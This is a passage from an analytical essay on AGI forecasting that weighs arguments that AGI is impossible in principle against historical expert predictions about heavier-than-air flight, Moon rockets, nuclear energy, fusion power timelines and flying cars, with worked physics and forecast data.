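More recent papers describe limits that also apply to people. In *Dual Computational Horizons*, Ganguly (2025) combines Gödel's theorem with chaos theory, which holds that imprecise measurements limit how far ahead a chaotic system can be forecast. He claims no new result in either field, and human forecasters face the same limit. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that general intelligence has no meaning apart from a stated range of tasks and resources. On that view, nobody can build a system that is general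 in an absolute sense, but people aren't general in that sense either. The objection doesn't apply if AGI is defined as the ability to do people's work, because that definition specifies a range of tasks, at least roughly.

### The brain as an existence proof

Human brains are physical objects with general intelligence, so physics permits general intelligence. This is the strongest reason not to group AGI with technologies that physics forbids, such as perpetual-motion machines, which have never had a working example.

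A more ambitious version of the argument concludes that a computer could do what a brain does. It uses a principle proposed by the physicist David Deutsch in 1985, that a universal computer (he had a quantum computer in mind) can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. If the brain is such a system, a computer could simulate it. Landgrebe and Smith answer that the principle is a conjecture, and that nobody could obtain the information a simulation would require, which is the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and of the brain's surroundings. They do not claim that the brain's behaviour would be uncomputable if somebody had that information.

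This is a good objection to copying a brain particle by particle but a poor one to AGI, because evolution produced intelligent brains without a mathematical model of one. Landgrebe and Smith are also materialists, so they accept that a physical system can be intelligent. Penrose holds that consciousness depends on quantum processes that no computation can reproduce, but if he is right, engineers might still build an intelligent machine that uses those processes.

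The existence of brains does not show that people can build AGI or how much it would cost. The Sun shows that nuclear fusion is possible, but nobody has built a fusion power station. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to get from the first nervous systems to human ones, and engineers might need some of what evolved along the way. A working example also does not necessarily show people how to copy it. Biologists have mapped all the connections between the roundworm *C. elegans*'s only 302 neurons, but Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023) noted that nobody could yet model the worm's behaviour.

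### How much never-mass the arguments support

To justify assigning any probability to AGI never arriving, an argument that it is impossible in principle must be sound and apply to every machine that people could build, not only to today's computers and methods. It must also show that machines can't do people's work, not only that they can't imitate people. The Lucas–Penrose argument requires us to know that our own reasoning is consistent, which we don't know, and even if it were sound, it would not show that a machine couldn't do people's work. Landgrebe and Smith have not proved that adequate models are impossible or that AGI needs them. The Ingenia Theorem does not establish that human behaviour is hard to learn.

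The conclusion of a failed proof can still be true, and somebody may yet repair one of these proofs or find a better one. About 1% is a reasonable probability for AGI being impossible in principle, and more than 3% would be hard to defend. The human brain shows that physics allows general intelligence, so most of that 1% is the chance that intelligence depends on something in living brains that people can never reproduce. A forecaster who gives AGI a 20% chance of never arriving must therefore attribute nearly all of that 20% to cost, difficulty, politics or a loss of interest.

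## Technologies that arrived after experts called them impossible

Scientists once argued against flying machines, Moon rockets and nuclear power about as confidently as some now argue against AGI, but engineers later built all three. Most of these critics started from sound physics, and their original texts usually show which step of their reasoning was wrong.

### Heavier-than-air flight

In late 1896 Baden Baden-Powell, the new secretary of the Aeronautical Society in London, wrote to leading scientists asking them to join. Lord Kelvin, the most eminent physicist in Britain, replied, "I have not the smallest molecule of faith in aerial navigation other than ballooning" (Pritchard, *Major B. F. S. Baden-Powell, Honorary Fellow*, 1956). Kelvin gave no reasons, so his letter shows only what he expected.

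The American astronomer Simon Newcomb did give reasons. His essay "The Outlook for the Flying-Machine" appeared in *The Independent* on 22 October 1903, two weeks after a machine built by Samuel Langley, head of the Smithsonian Institution, fell into the Potomac River. Newcomb (1906) reprinted the essay with changes in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields*. According to his preface, he also drew on an essay he had written for *McClure's Magazine*.

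Newcomb's most fundamental objection was the square–cube law. Doubling every dimension of a flying machine makes it eight times as heavy (2 × 2 × 2) but gives it only four times the wing area (2 × 2), so each square foot of wing must carry twice the weight. Newcomb imagined a machine that could fit in a watch-case and carry a button around a room, but he doubted that anyone could keep enlarging it until it carried a person. In *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901), he had predicted that the first successful flyer would carry nothing heavier than an insect.

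The arithmetic is correct. Orville and Wilbur Wright wrote in The Century magazine in 1908 that they had met the same effect as boys, when they built larger and larger copies of a toy helicopter and found that the bigger ones flew worse. But the lift from a wing depends on its speed as well as its area:

L = ½ ρ v² S C

Here L is the lift, ρ is the air density, v is the speed, S is the wing area, and C depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the air. In level flight, lift equals weight. If the weight increases eightfold and the area fourfold, v² must double, so the larger copy must fly about 1.41 times as fast. Its drag also increases eightfold if the shape and angle stay the same. Power is drag multiplied by speed, so the engine must supply about 11.3 times the power, or 41% more per pound of aircraft.

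Because of the square–cube law, large aircraft have to fly fast and need a lot of power. The law also limits their size, because doubling an aircraft's dimensions doubles the stress in its structure, until something breaks. That limit depends on the aircraft's materials and design. A fully loaded Boeing 747 carries about 155 pounds on each square foot of wing, roughly a hundred times as much as the Wrights' aircraft of 1903. With the same lift coefficient and at the same altitude, it would have to fly about ten times as fast, or around 300 miles an hour. Flaps raise the lift coefficient, so the 747 can take off more slowly.

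Newcomb knew that speed could make up for small wings. He accepted that a plate ten feet square would need to move at no more than a few hundred feet per second to hold up a man, but asked how anyone moving that fast could land. Once the machine stopped, he wrote, its owner would fall "a dead mass". But flight didn't require such speed. A man on such a plate puts about 1.5 pounds on each square foot, and the Wrights' aircraft carried nearly the same load at only about 44 feet per second because its curved wings met the air at a larger angle than the slight tilt Newcomb had in mind. An aircraft that loses its engine can also glide down. Otto Lilienthal had been gliding and landing in Germany since 1891, and the Wrights made nearly a thousand glides in the autumn of 1902.

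Newcomb's claim that known materials were inadequate had even less support. In 1901 he asked for a metal sheet twenty metres square and a millimetre thick, as stiff as a board and weighing no more than a ton. The Wrights stretched cloth over wooden ribs and braced two wings together with struts and wires, which made the pair stiff without a rigid sheet. Newcomb himself had applied the square–cube law only to machines built on the same model, and he conceded Alexander Graham Bell's point that a builder could escape it by combining many small units. He never calculated how much an engine and wings for one person would have to weigh.

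### What Newcomb ruled out

Many books quote Simon Newcomb as calling flight by heavier-than-air machines "unpractical and insignificant, if not utterly impossible". Today in Science History's *Simon Newcomb Quotes* has found no original source for that line. In his 1903 essay, Newcomb compared flight to squaring the circle but added that past experience did not force the conclusion that flight was impossible. He also thought it quite likely that natural forces discovered in the twentieth century would carry people between continents faster than a bird.

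In the 1906 version, which is less hopeful, Newcomb wrote that it was merely "not impossible" that the century would reveal such forces. He also declared that no combination of known substances, machinery and forces could make a practicable machine for flying people long distances, and that this had been demonstrated as completely as any physical fact could be. He allowed that a material a hundred times as strong as steel, or a way to reverse gravity, might change this, and he thought a huge airship more promising. He presented an engineering judgment about known means as though it were a physical limit.

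The Wrights refuted Newcomb's claim about long distances in October 1905, when they flew 24 miles using a petrol engine, wood, cloth and wire. Their first flights, of less than a thousand feet, had been too short to do so. Newcomb's book came out the year after the 24-mile flight. His reputation also affected how people received the news, and *They Wouldn't Believe* gives his supposed proof as one reason why Americans dismissed the first reports about the Wrights. Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight*, from 1911, says he had called the flying machine "a mechanical absurdity", and then quotes his narrower claim.

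### Control, and the million-year forecast

In September 1901, the month Newcomb's essay appeared in *McClure's*, Wilbur Wright gave a lecture to engineers in Chicago, quoted in *The Wright Brothers*. He told them that wings and engines were already good enough and that the remaining problem was to balance and steer. He was a little optimistic about the wings. The brothers' gliders lifted much less than the published tables of air pressure predicted, so they built their own testing machines and measured nearly fifty wing surfaces at angles from 0 to 45 degrees. They also designed their propellers by calculation, and these turned 66% of the engine's power into useful work, about a third more than Langley or Hiram Maxim had achieved.

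Two days after Langley's machine fell into the river, the New York Times published *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly* (1903). The article supposed that a bird with rudimentary wings might need a thousand years to evolve easy flight, and a bird with no wings ten thousand. It concluded that mathematicians and mechanics, working together continuously, might need one million to ten million years to produce a real flying machine. It gave no calculation for the increase from thousands of years to millions. It argued that living things adjust to their needs but a machine is passive, so small errors in its construction would probably be fatal.

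The Wrights avoided this problem by having the pilot balance the aircraft. They deliberately built one that would not right itself, and gave the pilot wings that twisted and rudders that moved so that he could correct it. Langley failed again on 8 December, and two days later the Times advised him to stop wasting his time and money on such experiments, as Futility Closet's *Pie in the Sky* (2011) recounts. The Wrights flew on 17 December. Their longest flight that day lasted 59 seconds and covered 852 feet against a twenty-mile-an-hour wind.

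The inventors had misjudged the date too. After the disappointing experiments of 1901, Wilbur told Orville that people would not fly for fifty years.

### Rockets to the Moon

In 1920 newspapers reported on a technical report by Robert Goddard, a physicist in Massachusetts, published by the Smithsonian. Goddard had calculated how much a rocket must weigh at launch to send one pound away from Earth for good. To prove that a rocket had gone that far, he suggested crashing flash powder into the unlit part of the Moon and watching for the light through a telescope.

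Astronautics Now's *Robert H. Goddard Story* reproduces much of the reply that the New York Times printed on 13 January 1920. The newspaper said that Goddard seemed to lack "the knowledge ladled out daily in high schools", because a rocket in a vacuum would have nothing to push against. In fact, a rocket pushes gas backwards, and the gas pushes the rocket forwards. A 100-kilogram rocket that throws out one kilogram of gas at 2,000 metres per second gains about 20 metres per second, with or without air around it. Goddard's report described tests in which he had fired small rockets in a near-vacuum.

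The newspaper accepted that rockets might carry instruments into the upper atmosphere, as Motherboard notes. In a later paragraph, transcribed in the We Love Garrett Reisman blog post *The NY Times debacle* (2008), it conceded that the rocket might reach the Moon if it gained enough speed before leaving the air. The Times printed a correction on 17 July 1969, the day after Apollo 11 launched. Astronautics Now complains that the correction's wording makes the matter sound unsettled in 1920, although the answer followed from Newton's laws. Goddard became secretive after the ridicule, and by this account American rocketry suffered as a result.

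In 1926 A. W. Bickerton, a retired chemistry professor, made a better argument that it was basically impossible for a projectile to escape Earth's gravity. It would need a speed of about seven miles a second, at which each gram has kinetic energy equal to 15,180 calories. Nitroglycerine, which Bickerton called the most violent explosive, releases less than 1,500 calories per gram. He reasoned that even with nothing to carry, the explosive has only a tenth of the energy it needs to escape.

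His energy figures are about right, but they matter only if the fuel has to escape. A rocket burns its fuel on the way and leaves the exhaust behind, so many grams of fuel can supply the energy for one gram of payload. The rocket equation, which Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published in Russia in 1903, gives the amount. When a rocket of mass m throws a small mass dm backwards at speed u, it gains a speed of u × dm/m. Adding up these gains as the fuel burns gives

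Δv = u ln(m₀ / m₁)

Here Δv is the total gain in speed, m₀ is the mass at launch, m₁ is the mass left after the fuel is used up, and ln is the natural logarithm.

If all of nitroglycerine's energy went into moving the exhaust, the exhaust speed u would be about 3.5 kilometres per second. Escape speed is 11.2 kilometres per second, so the ratio of starting mass to final mass, m₀/m₁, must be e^(11.2/3.5), or about 24.5. For each kilogram that escapes, the rocket burns 23.5 kilograms of fuel. That fuel releases about 35 million calories, more than twice the roughly 15 million that the escaping kilogram needs, and the exhaust carries away the rest.

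Real rockets also have to overcome air resistance and gravity during the climb, and their tanks and engines add weight. Engineers save weight by dropping empty stages on the way up. They also use better fuels than Bickerton considered, such as hydrogen and oxygen, which release about twice as much energy per gram as nitroglycerine. Chemical rockets can reach the Moon, but the low energy of their fuel means they have to be enormous. The Saturn V weighed about 2,900 tonnes at launch and sent about 45 tonnes towards the Moon. The Soviet probe Luna 1 reached escape speed in January 1959, 33 years after Bickerton's calculation.

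### Energy from the atomic nucleus

Ernest Rutherford discovered the atomic nucleus and knew as much about it as anyone alive. In September 1933 he told the British Association for the Advancement of Science that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms "was talking moonshine", according to the next day's London *Times*.

Rutherford was thinking of experiments like those of John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, who had split lithium nuclei with fast protons in his laboratory the year before. A proton that split a nucleus released over 30 times the energy it carried. But even at the higher voltages, only about one proton in a hundred million split a nucleus, because nearly all the protons lost their energy in the target first. The experimenters therefore put in roughly three million times as much energy as they got out. Rutherford was right that this was a very poor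 way to produce power.

Rutherford wrongly assumed that somebody would always have to supply a new projectile for each reaction. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read the *Times* report and soon thought of an alternative. Neutrons have no electric charge, so nuclei don't repel them as they repel protons. If one neutron could split a nucleus and release two more, those could split two more nuclei, and the reaction would supply its own projectiles.

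Let k be the average number of neutrons from each fission that cause another fission. One neutron becomes kᵍ neutrons after g generations. The chain reaction dies out if k is 0.9, but if k is 2, eighty generations produce about 10²⁴ neutrons, enough to split the atoms in roughly half a kilogram of uranium. A reactor operator holds k at 1 to keep the power steady.

Szilard applied for a patent in 1934, but he did not know which element would sustain a chain reaction, and his own searches failed. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found the first evidence that neutrons split uranium. The next year several groups, including Szilard's in New York, showed that each split released more than one new neutron on average. Enrico Fermi's team started the first self-sustaining chain reaction in Chicago on 2 December 1942, producing about half a watt. This demonstration came nine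 years after Rutherford's remark. The first nuclear power station to supply a public grid did not open until 1954, in the Soviet Union.

### Failures of nerve and failures of imagination

The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke discussed Newcomb, Bickerton and Rutherford in *Profiles of the Future* (1962) and distinguished two ways of being wrong about what is possible. In a failure of nerve, the critic has all the relevant facts but will not accept the conclusion they support. In a failure of imagination, the critic reasons correctly from the known facts but does not allow for vital ones that are still undiscovered.

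Bickerton's mistake was a failure of nerve, since Tsiolkovsky and Goddard had already published the calculation that refutes his argument. Rutherford's was a failure of imagination, because nobody in 1933 knew about uranium fission. Newcomb had the imagination to speculate freely about unknown forces and control over gravity, but he underrated what could be built with wood, cloth and petrol engines. A careful reader in 1926 could have found Bickerton's mistake by checking his argument, but nobody in 1933 could have found out which element would sustain a chain reaction by checking Rutherford's.

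Clarke's first law is that a distinguished but elderly scientist is almost certainly right when he says something is possible, and very probably wrong when he says it is impossible. He joked that in physics "elderly" meant over thirty. Kelvin was 72 when he wrote his letter, Newcomb 68 when his essay appeared, Rutherford 62 and Bickerton 84. Isaac Asimov added a corollary in 1977 that such scientists are probably right after all when the public rallies fervently around the idea they reject. The corollary does not apply to Newcomb, because most of the public agreed with him. According to The Century, people by 1900 classed believers in flight with the inventors of perpetual motion.

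Even if scientists are usually right about what is possible, a technology they consider possible may not arrive. Rule Forty-Two's *Welcome to the Future* lists inventions that Clarke said people had long expected, including cars, flying machines and spaceships, but also invisibility, levitation and immortality. In the article's somewhat lenient scoring, 39% of the predictions in Clarke's own chart of the future were correct.

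### Why three errors give no error rate

Newcomb, Bickerton and Rutherford each treated a limit on one way of building a machine as a limit on every way. Newcomb's limit applied to enlarged copies of a small flyer, Bickerton's to fuel that has to lift itself out of Earth's gravity, and Rutherford's to nuclei that have to be hit with a beam. The inventors succeeded with methods these limits did not cover, just as microscopists saw details smaller than Abbe's limit without violating his formula.

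The critics' expertise varied a good deal, as did the time it took to prove them wrong. Newcomb was an astronomer writing about engineering, while Rutherford was the leading authority on the subject he was discussing. The Wrights flew eight weeks after Newcomb's essay, but a generation passed between Bickerton's argument and the first spacecraft to escape Earth.

Newcomb also rejected the argument that flight is physically possible because birds fly, which resembles the argument that AGI is possible because human brains exist. He replied that a bird does not have to carry a 150-pound passenger and has muscles that no engineer could copy. Both points were true, but aircraft engineers never had to copy muscle because they could use a propeller and a fixed wing instead. AGI might likewise not require a copy of a brain.

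Three famous errors are not enough to calculate how often experts are wrong when they call a technology impossible. That requires a count of all such claims, including the correct ones, and people remember the wrong ones best. Three errors would be an error rate of 30% if experts had called ten technologies impossible, but only 1% if they had called 300 impossible. Clarke's "very probably wrong" implies a rate above 50%, but he supported it with examples rather than a count.

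## Why the expected date of fusion power kept moving

Rutherford wrongly dismissed power from the atomic nucleus, but some physicists who believed in it misjudged when it would arrive. In August 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, president of a United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva, predicted that people would learn to control the release of fusion energy within two decades. In December 2026 fusion is still a deferred technology, with no power station in existence, although several companies are raising large sums to build one.

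### What a fusion reactor has to do

Fusion joins light nuclei, whereas today's nuclear power stations split heavy ones. The easiest pair to join is deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. They produce a helium nucleus with 3.5 million electronvolts of energy and a neutron with 14.1 million. Because nuclei repel each other, they fuse only if they collide fast enough. The fuel must therefore be so hot that it becomes a plasma, a gas of separate nuclei and electrons.

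The neutrons escape from the plasma, but the helium nuclei can stay and heat it. Meanwhile the plasma loses heat by radiation and leakage. In the year of Bhabha's forecast, John Lawson, a British engineer, worked out in a secret report what a useful reactor would need. Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, extend his calculation. A plasma can stay hot without outside heating, a state called ignition, if the helium supplies as much heat as the plasma loses. For each cubic metre, that means

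¼ n² R E = C n² √T + 3nT / τ

The left side is the heat from the helium. On the right are the losses from radiation and from leakage. Here n is the number of nuclei per cubic metre, T is the temperature, R measures how readily the nuclei fuse at that temperature, E is the energy of each helium nucleus, and C is a constant. The confinement time, τ, is how long the plasma takes to leak as much heat as it contains. Rearranging gives

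n T τ = 3T² / (¼ R E − C √T)

The left side is now the triple product of density, temperature and confinement time, and the right side depends only on temperature. Physicists measure this temperature in thousands of electronvolts (keV), and 1 keV is about 11.6 million degrees. Below 4.3 keV, radiation removes more heat than the helium supplies, so no density or confinement time is enough. The requirement is lowest at 14 keV, or about 160 million degrees, where the triple product must reach 2.9 × 10²¹ keV s/m³. A plasma with 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic metre, far thinner than air, would have to hold its heat for about two seconds.

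Designers can trade density against confinement time. A tokamak, a ring-shaped machine, uses magnets to hold a low-density plasma. The best confinement times so far are a little under a second, although steady heating can sustain the plasma for much longer. Laser machines crush a pellet of fuel to very high density, and it burns in about a ten-billionth of a second. Designers have less freedom with temperature, because the nuclei fuse readily only within a limited range.

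A power station also has to run itself. Let Q be the fusion power divided by the heating power delivered to the plasma, a the efficiency of turning the plant's heat into electricity, and b the efficiency of turning electricity into plasma heating. For each unit of electricity the plant uses, it has this much left to sell:

ab(Q + 1) − 1

Q is the energy released by fusion divided by the energy used to heat the fuel. Suppose a plant delivers 50% of the electricity it uses to the fuel as heat, then converts 40% of that heat and the fusion energy back into electricity. For each unit of electricity it uses, the plant falls 0.6 units short at a Q of 1, breaks even at a Q of 4, and has 3.2 units left to sell at a Q of 20. Wurzel and Hsu estimate that practical power needs a Q of at least about 20 with magnets and about 100 with lasers, which waste more electricity.

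### Forty-five publications and a joke

Fusion researchers have long heard the joke that fusion is always thirty years away. In *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023) checked it against 45 publications. They give the period as 1985 to 2022, though the earliest publication is from 1986. They searched three literature databases for phrases such as "years away", chose quotations and converted each into a number of years, using the midpoint if it gave a range. They then fitted curves to two groups of forecasts, one for demonstration (the first fusion electricity on a grid) and one for the first commercial plant.

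The expected wait peaked at 29.2 years in 2006 for a demonstration and at 53.0 years in 2001 for commercial use. Both later fell. Takeda and colleagues also give the expected wait at ten-year intervals, and these figures match their demonstration curve for the years below. Adding the wait to the year gives the date researchers expected.

| Year | Expected wait for a demonstration | Implied date |
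|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 19.3 years | 2011 |
| 2002 | 28.3 years | 2030 |
| 2012 | 27.8 years | 2040 |
| 2022 | 17.8 years | 2040 |

In the 20 years from 1992 to 2012, the expected date of fusion power moved about 28 years later. Over the next decade it stayed at 2040, so the expected wait shortened by one year each year.

The curves fit loosely, explaining about a third of the variation in the demonstration forecasts and 45% in the commercial ones. Straight lines through the same data suggest that the wait shortened by 2.5 years per decade for demonstration and 4.3 for commercial power, but neither trend is statistically significant. The paper swaps these two slopes in one sentence.

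Takeda and colleagues also counted jokes as forecasts, which is a more serious problem. They reasoned that a writer who repeats a joke probably shares the attitude behind it. About a dozen of the 46 entries in their table only repeat some version of the joke. "Fusion has been 50 years away since I was a boy" counts as a forecast of 50 years, and so does a 2011 book that mentioned the joke to argue against it. In these entries, the joke's number was 50 between 1996 and 2011, 40 in 2014 and 2015, and 30 from 2018. Part of the fall in the predicted wait for commercial fusion therefore comes from people telling the joke with a smaller number.

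Few of the demonstration forecasts are jokes, and they are better evidence, but they also have faults. One entry lists a 2035 date for a self-heating plasma as a date for electricity. The review supports the broad conclusion that expectations slipped badly in the 1990s and have since steadied, but it does not support precise figures.

### What the experiments achieved

The machines improved enormously while the forecast dates slipped. *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) compiles the triple products that experiments have reached. The last column compares four tokamaks with the minimum for ignition.

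| Tokamak | Year | Triple product (keV s/m³) | Shortfall from ignition |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-3, Soviet Union | 1969 | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ | 145,000 times |
| TFR, France | 1974 | 1.3 × 10¹⁸ | 2,200 times |
| Alcator C, United States | 1984 | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 24 times |
| TFTR, United States | 1995 | 7.9 × 10²⁰ | 3.7 times |

From 1969 to 1995 the triple product rose nearly 40,000-fold, doubling about every 20 months. Progress on this measure then stopped, and as of August 2025 no tokamak had beaten TFTR's result.

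That record also makes TFTR look closer to success than it was. In that experiment, its nuclei were at 43 keV, far above the best temperature, and its Q was only 0.16. The highest Q in any tokamak is 0.63, from the Joint European Torus (JET) in Britain in 1997. A single JET run in 2023 produced more fusion energy, 69 megajoules, but had a Q of 0.37. JET's operators were aiming for longer runs and preparing for a larger machine, not trying to break the Q record.

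In the 2020s, laser experiments reached a higher Q (energy released divided by energy delivered) than tokamaks had. At the National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California, lasers heat the inside of a small metal container, and the resulting X-rays crush a fuel pellet. NIF's best Q in 2019 was about 0.03. On 5 December 2022 the lasers delivered about 2 megajoules and the pellet released 3.1, giving a Q of 1.5. This was the first controlled fusion experiment to release more energy than it received. Seven more shots had done so by April 2025, when one released 8.6 megajoules, a Q of 4.13.

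NIF's Q leaves out the electricity its lasers waste. John Holdren, a plasma physicist and former science adviser to President Obama, accounts for this loss in *Notes on the Recent Hype about Imminence of Commercial Fusion Energy* (Belfer Center, 2024, updated January 2026). He estimates that the 8.6 megajoules would yield at best 5 megajoules of electricity, about an eightieth of what the shot consumed. By a similar calculation, JET fell short by a factor of 70. NIF also fires at most about two shots a day, while a power station would need about ten a second. Each fuel pellet costs around $10,000 and would have to cost a few cents. NIF has shown that a laser can ignite fuel, but has made little progress towards doing it cheaply and continuously.

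### Whether money explains the delay

Many fusion researchers blame the delay on a lack of funding. In 1976 the US Energy Research and Development Administration published a plan that tied the date of a demonstration reactor to the budget. The reactor would run in about 1990 with the highest spending, in about 2005 with moderate spending, and might never run with the lowest. American spending later fell below that lowest level, so the missed dates don't show that the faster schedules were wrong.

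Paz-Soldan, who directs Columbia University's fusion research centre, makes the same case in *Why Fusion was Always 30 Years Away*. He says that funding roughly followed the price of oil, surging after the energy crisis of the 1970s and collapsing when oil became cheap in the late 1980s, and that the field then stagnated for about twenty years. The tokamak record fits the later part of this account, because the best triple product rose less than sevenfold between 1984 and 1995 and then stopped improving. But it had risen about 65-fold between 1969 and 1974, before the surge in funding could have had much effect.

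Lack of money also doesn't explain Bhabha's mistake well. In 1975, when his two-decade forecast ran out, American budgets had not yet collapsed, and the best tokamak was still about 2,000 times short of ignition. Early experimenters had found that plasma escaped from magnetic fields much faster than simple theory predicted, and in 1955 nobody knew enough about plasma to say how many such problems there were.

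In 1982 physicists discovered that a tokamak plasma can suddenly begin to hold its heat much better once the heating power is high enough. Designers have relied on this effect ever since, but for decades they couldn't reliably predict how much power it takes. Swiss physicists did not publish a model that does so until 2026 (Lee, 2026, *Physicists Finally Solve a 40-Year-Old Mystery About Fusion Plasma*). More funding might have produced the answer sooner, but the planners of 1976 could not have given a reliable date for it.

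Materials may be a harder problem than plasma. The neutrons from deuterium–tritium fusion weaken most structural materials and make most metals radioactive. A power station might have to replace its inner parts so often that it loses money, and the radioactivity would make them difficult to replace. Tritium barely exists in nature, so the station would also have to make its own by bombarding lithium with neutrons, and keep the radioactive gas from escaping. Holdren considers these problems not much easier than breaking even on energy.

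Large budgets have not prevented delays in recent projects. The European Union, China, Russia, the United States, Japan, South Korea and India agreed in 2006 to build ITER, a tokamak in southern France, and expected to switch it on in 2016. Its managers now plan to begin research in 2034 and deuterium–tritium experiments in 2039, four years later than previously scheduled. Faulty parts and the difficulty of assembling components from many countries caused much of the delay.

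A lack of money probably explains much of the stagnation from the late 1980s to the 2000s. But even with enough money, the 1976 planners might not have delivered a reactor by 1990, because their schedule also depended on researchers solving several problems on time, and some of those problems are still unsolved.

### Fusion projects in late 2026

ITER's construction is now going better. In *全球最大“人造太阳”建造又有新进展*, a report for China's Xinhua news agency, 罗 (2026) writes that workers installed the seventh of nine sections of the reactor's core on 25–26 November and that the organisation expects to install the other two by the second quarter of 2027. World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reported in July that the sixth had gone in almost six months early, though that was against the revised schedule. ITER's designers project a triple product of up to 7.4 × 10²¹, about nine times TFTR's record,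 but the machine will not generate electricity.

Commonwealth Fusion Systems (2026), a company in Massachusetts, raised $1 billion in July, bringing its total to $4 billion. Its tokamak, SPARC, uses stronger magnets to reach similar conditions in a much smaller machine. The company once planned to start it in 2025, but Wurzel and Hsu list 2027 as the projected date. In *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*, an August post on the company's blog, Shankland (2026) wrote that SPARC would be the second machine, after NIF, to pass a Q of 1. That would be the first new Q record for a tokamak since 1997. SPARC would test the plasma physics, but not whether a power station could survive years of neutron bombardment.

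Helion, a company in Washington State, has promised electricity much sooner than most of its competitors and has already moved its dates. It originally said that as early as 2024 its prototype, Polaris, could produce more electricity than it used. It now aims only to show that Polaris can turn some fusion energy into electricity. *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (Neuhauser, 2026) reported in September that the company had also removed from its website a prediction that its first power station, Orion, would produce electricity by 2028. Helion now promises "initial operations" that year, without defining them, and an executive has said that full power will not come before 2029 or 2030.

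Helion plans to fuse deuterium with helium-3, which produces fewer neutrons than deuterium–tritium but is harder to ignite. If nuclei and electrons are equally hot, it needs a triple product about 18 times as high. Helion hopes to avoid that requirement by keeping the nuclei much hotter than the electrons and by recovering most of the energy it puts in. Neuhauser describes two critical papers from 2026. In one, Karl Lackner, a German plasma physicist, found that the temperature difference probably wouldn't last in a power station. In the other, Timothée Nicolas, a French plasma physicist, calculated that a machine like Polaris probably wouldn't produce enough fusion energy to cover its losses. Helion replies that its machine recovers energy more efficiently than older estimates suggest and finishes each pulse before the nuclei cool, but only a published result from Polaris could settle the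 dispute.

Investors are still funding fusion. A week after Neuhauser's report, Helion added $35 million to a funding round, bringing the round to $500 million (Stiffler, 2026, *Helion funding round grows to $500M amid uncertainty*). In August, Pacific Fusion broke ground on a research and manufacturing campus in New Mexico (NNSA, the US nuclear-weapons agency, 2026). Holdren would still bet against a successful commercial reactor before 2050.

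### How to count fusion

Fusion power was forecast in 1955 and 1964 but is still absent today. It is a censored case, meaning that it could still arrive, and its record of progress is a reason to expect that it will. Cold fusion is also absent from the electricity grid, but it has no comparable series of improving measurements, so it is much more likely never to arrive.

The triple product measures how close a plasma is to ignition, but not how long a reactor wall will last or what a pellet will cost. The probability that fusion never arrives depends heavily on what counts as arrival. It is zero for a laboratory experiment that releases more energy than it receives, because NIF did this in 2022. For a plant that supplies net electricity to a grid, about 10% seems reasonable, since known physics allows it and several well-funded groups are trying. For fusion that competes on price with other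 sources of electricity, 30% is easier to defend. Holdren expects even a working reactor to have difficulty matching the cost of nuclear fission.

These probabilities are a better way to count deferred technologies than a simple yes or no. Suppose 30 of the 100 technologies on an old list have not arrived, and ten of those 30 resemble fusion, each with a 10% chance of never arriving. Those ten add one expected permanent failure to the count. Even if the other 20 never arrive, the expected share of permanent failures is 21%, compared with 30% if every missing technology is counted as a failure.

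## Flying cars and supersonic airliners

Engineers built flying cars and supersonic airliners decades ago, whereas nobody has yet built a fusion power station. A flying car won official certification in the 1950s, and Concorde carried paying passengers for 27 years, but neither became an ordinary way to travel. Their histories show how a technology can work and still fail to spread, which is a different risk for AGI from never working at all.

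### Flying cars before 1960

The American aircraft pioneer Glenn Curtiss exhibited a car with detachable wings in 1917, but it managed only short hops. Waldo Waterman flew a better one in California in 1937. Writers on the subject often quote Henry Ford's 1940 prediction that "a combination airplane and motorcar is coming". Ford gave no date and did not say how many people would own one. If a single working vehicle is enough to fulfill the prediction, Waterman's already had.

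After the Second World War, the aircraft company Convair hoped to sell 160,000 flying cars, each a small car attached beneath a detachable wing and engine. A prototype ran out of fuel and crashed in November 1947, and Convair abandoned the project.

The engineer Molt Taylor got further with his Aerocar. It first flew in 1949, and the US aviation authority certified it in 1956. The driver towed the wings and tail behind the car as a trailer and could attach them in about five minutes. A manufacturer offered to mass-produce the Aerocar if Taylor collected 500 orders. He collected about half that many and built only about six Aerocars. Owners used them, and a radio station in Portland, Oregon, flew one for traffic reports. The Aerocar therefore passed the tests of demonstration and, for a few people, practical use.

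### Why one vehicle does both jobs badly

An aircraft has to be light, but a car needs bumpers, a transmission and a body that can survive a collision. The Aerocar weighed about 1,500 pounds empty and could take off at up to 2,100, which left 600 pounds for two people, their luggage and fuel. The Cessna 172, an ordinary light aircraft that went on sale in 1956, had an engine of similar power, could carry over 900 pounds and flew about 20 miles an hour faster. On the road, the Aerocar was slower than a normal car and much easier to damage, and a dent that a driver would ignore on a car can make an aircraft unsafe to fly.

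The Aerocar also needed a runway, so its owner usually had to drive to an airfield. Anyone willing to do that could drive there in an ordinary car, fly in an ordinary aircraft and rent another car on arrival. The owner needed a pilot's licence, which in the United States takes at least 40 hours of flying, and could not fly in bad weather.

A vehicle that takes off vertically doesn't need a runway, but hovering takes a lot of power. The minimum is

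P = W^(3/2) / √(2ρA)

where W is the vehicle's weight in newtons, ρ is the density of the air and A is the total area that the rotors sweep. Large rotors need less power because they push a lot of air down slowly, while small ones push less air down faster. Suppose that a vehicle has a mass of 1,000 kilograms and its rotors sweep 10 square metres, roughly the outline of a family car. It needs at least 196 kilowatts to hover, whereas a car driving at 100 kilometres an hour needs about 15. It also blows air downwards at about 140 kilometres an hour, enough to throw gravel at bystanders, and small, fast rotors are loud. Rotors with four times the area would halve the power, but the vehicle would no longer fit in a traffic lane.

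Wings solve part of this problem. With wings that produce ten times as much lift as drag, the same vehicle can cruise at 180 kilometres an hour on about 50 kilowatts. Many designers therefore use rotors for take-off and wings for the journey. The aircraft must then switch from one to the other in the air, a manoeuvre called transition.

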